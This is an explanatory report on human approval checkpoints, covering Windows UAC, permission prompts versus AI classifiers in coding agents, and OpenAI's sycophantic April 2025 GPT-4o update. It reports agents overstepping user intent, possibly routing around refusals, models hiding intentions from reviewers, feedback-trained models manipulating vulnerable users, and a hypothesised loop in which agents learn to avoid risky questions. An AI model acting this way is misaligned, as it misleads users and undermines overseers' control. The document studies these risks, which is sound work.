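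DeVaan replied to this criticism in the post, arguing that the problem was not a vulnerability, because nobody had shown a way for malicious software to get onto the computer without the owner's consent. UAC was also "not a security boundary", meaning that Microsoft didn't promise it would stop a program that was already running. Clever malware would avoid actions that needed administrator rights anyway.

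Many commenters on the post accepted the quieter default but wanted one exception, a prompt whenever anything tried to change the UAC level. One compared it to having a child's friend in the house, who could take a drink from the fridge without asking but shouldn't remove the lock from a bedroom door. Another pointed out that most people would change the level once, if ever, so the extra prompt would hardly bother them.

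Microsoft gave in about three hours after defending the design, according to istartedsomething's *Microsoft changes Windows 7 UAC control* (2009), an account by one of the critics. Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced that changing the UAC level would require confirmation, much as changing a password requires the old one. It also announced a related fix already on the way, but Microsoft kept the quieter default.

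So user feedback led Microsoft to add a checkpoint as well as to remove some. This one was unusually easy to add because it caused almost no annoyance, and the people asking for it were technically skilled, well organized and writing publicly on Microsoft's own blog while the product was still unfinished. Microsoft also had to consider its reputation after Vista, as several commenters pointed out. It would have been much harder to persuade Microsoft to add a prompt that interrupted everyone twice a day, even if that prompt prevented more harm.

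### Windows since then

Windows 11 still has User Account Control (UAC), and Microsoft still adds and removes prompts. From September 2024, Windows required a UAC prompt before repairing certain installed applications, and Microsoft tightened the requirement in August 2025. People then started getting unexpected prompts from some programs, including the design software AutoCAD. Microsoft's *Unexpected UAC prompts when running MSI repair operations* (2025) says that updates from late October 2025 removed these prompts for some affected programs.

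Microsoft has also built a stricter system, described in its *Administrator protection*. People work without administrator rights until a task needs them, and then confirm their identity, for instance with a PIN or a fingerprint. Windows creates temporary rights for that task in a separate hidden account and destroys them when the program closes. Every administrator task needs approval, including the changes to Windows settings that the Windows 7 default let through. This makes the system closer to Vista than to Windows 7, though it requires more than Vista's single click.

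The rollout has been slow. Microsoft included the feature in the notes for its October 2025 update, then announced on November 17 that it would arrive at a future date. Microsoft gives no reason in the change log of *October 28, 2025—KB5067036 (OS Builds 26200.7019 and 26100.7019) Preview* (2025). The feature began to roll out again on August 27, 2026, and Microsoft doesn't classify it as a formal security boundary, according to *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). It is off by default, and Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists it the same way for the next annual version of Windows.

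Some programs are still written to run with administrator rights at all times and need changes to work with administrator protection. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) explains how to make them. Vista's prompts put pressure on software companies because nearly all of their customers saw them. Administrator protection puts less pressure on them because it is off by default, and a company whose program doesn't work properly with it can tell the few customers who complain to turn it off.

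## Permission prompts in AI coding agents, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work largely by itself. If someone asks it to fix a broken login page, it reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. It runs the same commands a programmer would type, so it can do most of what the programmer can, including deleting a database or sending a password to a stranger's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, at first guarded against this by stopping to ask the user for permission, much as Windows Vista did with User Account Control.

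### How an agent asks, and how people stop it asking

Claude Code has several permission modes. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the user approves or rejects each one. A developer can get dozens or hundreds of these approval prompts a day.

The simplest way to reduce permission prompts is an allow-rule, which approves a type of command in advance. A rule that covers only the project's own tests is fairly safe, but one that covers every command beginning with "python" allows almost anything, because it approves any Python program.

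A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, so more commands can run without a prompt. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts, so it needs no maintenance, but it offers no protection. Many people use it even though the option that starts it is called "dangerously skip permissions".

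Users can also let a second AI model decide whether to grant permission. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and OpenAI calls its version Auto-review.

Plan mode moves the human decision to before the editing starts. The agent explores the project without editing it and writes a plan, which the user can approve, change or send back.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview. Manual mode, then the default, was safe, but it didn't let users start a large task and walk away. Anthropic recommended running auto mode in isolated environments because the mode reduced the risk of skipping permissions but didn't eliminate it.

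Auto mode lets the agent read files freely and edit files inside the project, because programmers keep old versions and can review the changes later. The classifier, a separate call to an AI model, checks most other actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides instead.

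In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. That seems fair, since some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had rejected them.

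Auto mode nevertheless became the default within months. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another mode. Anthropic also stopped charging those users for the computing the classifier used. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week, for new sessions on the same kinds of plan.

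By November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. Other users can switch back to Manual mode, but its command approval prompts now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, so it removes some opportunities to redirect the agent as well as some approvals.

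### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's agent, Codex, relied more on a sandbox from the start. By default it can edit files in one folder and run commands inside the sandbox, and it asks for approval only when it needs to go further. In late April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends those requests to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped for a person.

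In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions that went too far in trying to help. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and isn't meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

OpenAI was slower to change the default, and its documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer in May 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends that people who get too many mundane requests first fix the sandbox's boundary, rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving them. This would also help a human reviewer, who would get fewer requests if the sandbox already covered routine work.

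### Users had already removed much of the checkpoint

Both companies argue that the prompts had stopped protecting many users. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was rising by about a percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had broad rules, such as the one for Python, that amount to almost the same thing. It isn't clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, but even in the second case, about a quarter of users had approved nearly everything in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules inside OpenAI, along with a rule that always let Codex start an unrestricted copy of itself.

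These users removed the prompts without being ordered to, and a programmer working alone has no rival to keep up with. Such a programmer probably also has more reason to keep the prompt than a manager has to keep somebody else's, because the programmer would suffer much of the harm if the agent deleted the wrong files. But the interruptions come all day and disasters are rare, so even a programmer exposed to both mostly experiences the delay. One programmer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

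Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy suggests that people rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without it in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. People who approve every step have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run may watch it and step in when it goes wrong.

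That could be a sensible way to supervise, but like watching a dashboard, it isn't a human checkpoint. An interruption can't undo a command that has already finished. The rise in automatic approval also has innocent explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some people may have taken time to find the mode they preferred all along, as Anthropic acknowledges in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

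The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier doesn't show whether people were reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it gets, which doesn't prove that it isn't checking them. A better test is to plant a command that people should refuse and see whether they approve it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran this test through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Because only the text changed, approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

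The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each side caught what the other missed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode caught alone. The human testers caught only about 5% of what auto mode missed, so requiring their approval as well would have added a great many interruptions for very little extra safety.

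The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

But fatigue during the session can't be the main problem, because even at the start the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their own work, or failed to understand the commands. They may also not have cared much, since the code wasn't theirs and they were being paid to finish a task.

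The most serious objections to the study are that last possibility and that the company selling auto mode commissioned it. People probably do take more care with their own work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the practitioners who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But a third admitted they had become less careful over time, and people tend to overrate their own diligence. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing. To match auto mode, ordinary users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so the study could greatly overstate human carelessness and auto mode would still perform better, at least on commands that are clearly dangerous.

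### Harder cases for the automated check

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that auto mode still let through 11% of the planted commands, although he agreed that it was better than constantly asking people for approval. It does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. It let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Many were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check, but the classifier also allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check.

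Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested the spring version, before Anthropic's later improvements. Still, a person should have an advantage in this kind of case, because the user who wrote "my stale job" knows which job it is, while the classifier has to infer it. Ji and colleagues didn't give people the same test, so it isn't known how many users would have noticed the wrong job number in a prompt.

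People and classifiers share a different weakness, as both usually judge a command by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. Depending on the project's settings, the command deletes either those files alone or the source code too, but the prompt would look the same.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode's design with other companies' models in place of Claude. On a set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval at all. When the researchers hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. These results suggest that checking the text of a command can't do much about harm that isn't in the text, though they don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it.

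Stricter checking blocked too much harmless work. When Wu and colleagues gave their own AI reviewer only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks. They then ran each command in a sealed copy of the project, recorded what it changed, and gave the reviewer a short report before deciding whether to keep the result. With this report, the reviewer blocked only 1% of the harmless versions, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

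### Fewer serious harms, and more code

Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. For sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, an AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. It found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

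This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have contained more opportunities for serious harm. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 160 sessions in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, perhaps because agents in auto mode run longer and do more that looks odd. The rates would be about 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode.

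Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. People who wanted an agent that runs for hours may already have been more productive, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure code quality. Managers still find figures like this persuasive. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. A company can see these gains on a dashboard within a month.

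Unlike the invoice office, Anthropic measured harm as well as speed, which makes the case for the change much stronger than output figures alone would. But this example is less useful for separating the effects of measurement from those of competition, because OpenAI had released its own automated reviewer months before Anthropic changed the default.

### The old prompt was a poor human check

Anthropic's data suggest that the prompt had become a checkpoint in name only for many users, and that its replacement stops more of the clearly dangerous commands. They don't show that people are bad at supervising agents in general, because the prompt was a poor way to get their judgement. A typical prompt shows a single line of code in the middle of other work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such command prompts are the most common kind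 in commercial products and the least informative. People have more information when they review a plan or a before-and-after comparison of a file.

Uninformative prompts also encourage people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of 290 reports involving agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had shown the command but not its effect on the files.

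Anthropic's own figures show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions. A plan is in plain language, it arrives at a natural pause, and the user has an opinion about it. Users still pay attention to some of what the agent shows them, or they would approve plans as readily as individual actions.

The two rates measure different things, though. Someone may reject a plan because it uses the wrong design or misses a feature, which is little evidence that they would spot a dangerous step. A plan also can't list every command, and the agent may improvise when it runs into an obstacle. Plan review is probably better for deciding what the agent should do, but something else has to catch unplanned commands. Claude Code now combines the two, since when a user approves a plan, the first option for continuing is normally auto mode.

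Clearer prompts may help too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in ordinary words, such as reading recent bank transactions. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

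Yan's task was easier in some ways, because more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal and the whole day involved only 18 decisions. Some of the overreach was also so mild that refusing it hardly mattered. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve each action individually let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The two rates therefore can't establish how much programmers would benefit from better wording. But Microsoft had greatly improved people's understanding of its prompts by redesigning them, and Anthropic compared auto mode only with its existing prompts.

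Fewer prompts alone may not make people careful again. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending more requests can make an agent less safe. But in Yan's study, a model filtered the prompts for a second group, who decided on only ten actions, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, or perhaps understanding each action matters more than having fewer to review.

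A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and set 114 of the 140 to "ask". When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. People apparently like to keep a decision for themselves even when they will usually say yes, so a programmer who insists on manual approval may not always be safer.

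### When no person decides

The customers in Vorwerck's article still make some decisions themselves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." He leaves auto mode when a session touches live systems and checks each action by hand.

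Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so they may be more careful than most. But their exceptions make sense. A mistake in a project folder is usually easy to undo, while a message to a colleague or a change to a live system affects people who never agreed to the risk. A programmer may also know of reasons to hold back that a classifier can't find in the conversation, such as a colleague being in the middle of a delicate repair.

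Users can also learn something about an agent by refusing its requests. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal, and became suspicious. With an automated check, much of this exchange happens between two AI models. At Gusto, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Each block may mean the agent tried to do something it shouldn't, but if the agent then finds another route, the user may never look into the attempt.

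Programmers reviewing actions themselves overlook different things, but when one classifier replaces them, its blind spots affect everyone who relies on it at once. Fixes to the classifier also reach everyone at once, faster than anyone could improve the attention of all those programmers. After the safety organization Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

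The power to decide what counts as dangerous also moves from the user toward the vendor. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts is often an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Claude Code lets users add their own rules and trusted services, but Anthropic writes the default rules and benefits when Claude runs longer and people use it more. Anthropic has good reasons to prevent disasters that would embarrass it, but less reason to prevent small ones that customers never trace back to the classifier.

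For most users, the main human check is now a review of the finished code. Zhou once started an agent at ten in the evening, and it worked until five and left three pull requests for the morning. Reviewing finished code is easier than judging a hundred separate commands, and the reviewer can see what the agent did to the code. But this review comes too late to prevent a leaked password or a deleted database. The approach also relies more heavily on code review, which was already under strain at the software company whose engineers had doubled their output with AI.

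## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and training on user ratings

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy means a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

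A programmer who turns off permission prompts can turn them back on, but user ratings can have a deeper effect because a company can train on them and so change the model for everyone. OpenAI trained the April update on user ratings, then relied on users' reactions again when it released the model despite the doubts of some of its own testers.

### How ratings change a model

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict text. Its developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People can't score millions of answers by hand, so developers commonly collect a sample of human choices between answers and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people would like better.

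To train ChatGPT, OpenAI combines scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The effect of such a score depends on its weight. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they are about to quit their job to sell a product nobody has ordered. A frank answer gets 8 out of 10 on the older scores and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Raising their share to two-fifths makes the flattering answer win by 7.2 to 6.8, so the model learns to flatter even though nobody wanted it to.

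In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the update's changes had together weakened the influence of the main score that had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. User ratings are a likely cause of the sycophancy, though OpenAI doesn't say in its account how much of it came from them.

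### The testers' doubts and the users' approval

OpenAI put new versions of the model through four kinds of check, in roughly this order:

| Check | What it involved | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked with the model to see how it behaved | Some felt that it was slightly off |
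| Safety evaluations | Tests mostly for misuse, plus topics such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | A small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, choices and usage | Users seemed to like it |

Safety evaluations could formally block a launch, but the impressions of expert testers, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", could not. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers didn't explicitly name it as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

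OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

The decision is easier to criticize with hindsight. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and most of those turn out fine, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. But the A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people should tend to like a model that flatters them. Running the test on ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident but no more likely to find the problem.

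Unlike in cases of approval fatigue, the launch decision was still a working human checkpoint. The people making it knew about the objection, but they chose to follow a favourable measurement over a vague impression.

OpenAI also reversed the decision quickly. It finished the rollout on Friday, and by Sunday it could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. This is some evidence against the idea that institutions are slow to correct such mistakes, but the old model was ready to use and the flattery was bad enough to notice within a weekend. OpenAI might have kept a model that was only slightly too agreeable.

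### What OpenAI promised, and what lasted into 2026

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. That would give the testers' doubts some of the force that safety evaluations already had. The company also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
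- give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions
- change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy
- give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback
- let more users try models before release, possibly in an opt-in "alpha" phase
- let people choose among several default personalities
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

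OpenAI continued to keep some of the promises that outsiders can check. On January 22, 2026, its *Model release notes* announced a small change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a later model, and gave instructions for choosing a different style. The entry lists no known limitations, so it only partly fulfils the promise about communication.

OpenAI's promise to block launches is much harder to check, because blocked launches don't appear in its release notes. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the checkpoint is working or going unused.

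OpenAI also still had the same reasons to train on ratings. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, including its speed and personalization, as rivals narrowed the company's lead, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality*. Wall Street Journal passages quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* report that Altman's memo referred to "user signals", which came from side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. The Journal's sources credited these signals with much of GPT-4o's popularity, though early versions trained heavily on them had not improved much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

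Using this data doesn't break a promise, since OpenAI had said only that it would interpret feedback more carefully. OpenAI has also overruled some users, announcing that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite protests from people who found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because of its added guardrails. But Fortune (2026) reported that only about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, so the decision probably did OpenAI little harm.

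### From flattering answers to easy approvals

The April update affected conversations, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) describes how a similar process could affect people who supervise AI agents. Overseers who are alert read an agent's plan and sometimes refuse it, but when they are tired they quickly approve it if it sounds fluent. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified, easy-to-skim plans. Those plans give the next overseer less reason to stop and think, so the next approvals are an even worse guide to what the agent should do.

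As with the thumbs-up button, this can happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and did not test it experimentally, so it remains a hypothesis.

There is reasonable evidence that people approve more carelessly as requests pile up, including the falling rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. There is less evidence that developers train agents on these approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove, but a company can track these figures without training on them. They also mention a shift toward AI feedback in training. If an AI model scores the agent's work, tired humans have less influence on what the agent learns, though the scoring model may have learned the same preferences from earlier human ratings.

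### Do people dislike being made to think?

The loop also depends on people favouring designs that demand less of them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who were shown a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

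Some participants had no help from an AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, and one version added a warning when the AI's confidence was low. The remaining three designs tried to make people think for themselves by having them choose before seeing the suggestion, wait thirty seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

When the AI was wrong, people chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the designs that encouraged thought. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% of the time with those that encouraged thought. Without any AI they found it 49% of the time, so when the AI was wrong, even the better designs left people doing worse than they did with no AI.

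Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence is mixed. Participants rated these more demanding designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), although the differences in trust and preference could have been due to chance. Those differences were clearer among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also benefited most from the demanding designs. The more participants liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, but this correlation doesn't show that the extra effort lowered the ratings.

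Overall accuracy may matter more to a company choosing a design. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with the demanding ones. People using the demanding designs caught more of the AI's mistakes, but the similar overall accuracy suggests that they also rejected more of its correct answers. A manager comparing the averages would see almost no gain from the extra complexity, and would be right to choose the simpler design unless the AI's mistakes included rare disasters like those in the earlier model.

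### People rate flattery well

The evidence that people like agreeable AI is stronger. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or criticized them.

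People who talked with the flattering model came away about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the quality of its answers 9 to 15% higher across the experiments, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In a separate experiment, telling people whether the advice came from an AI or a person didn't change its effect on their judgement.

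The comparison in the live chat was rather extreme. Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to their 2025 preprint of the same title. Some participants may have disliked being scolded. A model that was honest but fair might have lost fewer points, but the experiments did not include such a neutral option.

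*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real conversations with Anthropic's Claude could displace the user's own judgement, by confirming false beliefs, making moral judgements for the user, or taking over personal decisions. For example, some users asked Claude what to text a romantic partner and apparently sent its words unchanged. AI models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to displace the user's judgement.

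They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over about a year. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to displace their judgement, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't fit their values, and these users often showed signs of regret.

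One would expect this pattern if ratings capture only the harm people notice. People can give a thumbs-down when they regret sending a message, but they have no reason to if they have come to believe a conspiracy theory.

Sharma and colleagues caution that users chose which conversations to rate, and that nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers mostly measured potential harm, and some people may sincerely want to hand over certain decisions. A person who asks for a finished cover letter and likes the result hasn't necessarily lost anything.

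### What training does with these preferences

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average conversations could easily miss this behavior.

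Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and the models were trained only on the simulated users' feedback. Companies combine user feedback with other scores, which can limit its effect. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which researchers at Anthropic could compare with raw user ratings. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out answers that displaced the user's judgement, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and let the preference model pick the best. Picking from more answers made little difference to how much the chosen ones displaced the user's judgement.

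So this preference model didn't favor the kind of answers users apparently liked, but it didn't correct the problem either. Together with the GPT-4o case, this suggests that the danger depends heavily on how much weight a developer gives raw user ratings.

### Would such a model ask for permission less often?

Training might weaken human checkpoints, depending on what the developer counts as success. If the model learns from a rating at the end of a task, training can discourage questions, because each one risks annoying the user. If it learns from the share of its requests that users approve, it could keep asking often while avoiding the important questions.

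Suppose an agent has to take ten harmless actions and one risky one, and its user approves all the harmless ones but refuses the risky one half the time. If the agent asks about all eleven, its average approval rate is about 95%. If it asks about only the harmless ones, the rate is 100%. The user still sees ten requests and may feel in control.

In some agents, the surrounding software decides when to show a permission prompt, so the model can't skip it. But the model might still choose steps that don't trigger a prompt, describe a risky step in reassuring words, or stop asking its own questions, such as which of two databases the user meant. A test would have to check for all three behaviors.

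The easiest test would adapt the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who already counted asking for consent as one way an answer could respect the user's judgement. Researchers could write a few hundred tasks in which a careful agent should ask before acting, and collect 32 responses to each, including some that ask and some that go ahead. They would then use a preference model trained on raw user ratings to select the best response to each task. If 40% of all responses ask first but only 15% of the selected ones do, training on those ratings would probably teach the agent to ask less. The researchers would also need tasks where asking is pointless, because an agent that drops only needless questions has improved.

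That test would show what the ratings reward, but not the effect of fatigue. To study the loop, researchers could train three copies of the same agent on the same tasks. One would learn from approvals by rested reviewers, another from approvals by the same people late in a long session, and the third from an independent check of whether each action was right. Fresh reviewers would then look for planted errors in all three agents' plans. If they missed more errors from the agent trained by tired reviewers than from the one trained by rested reviewers, that would support the hypothesis. If those two agents did equally badly compared with the third, approval would be a poor measure even when reviewers are alert. The researchers would have to repeat the training for several rounds, because the hypothesis is that each round makes the problem worse.

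Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its user shows signs of fatigue. This could work with records from real use, but the result would be hard to interpret because work late in a session may differ from work at the start. A drop in questions after a new release would also be ambiguous, because a company can cause one by changing the agent's instructions, as with Claude Code's auto mode, without training on approvals.

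## Review deadlines at the US drug and patent offices

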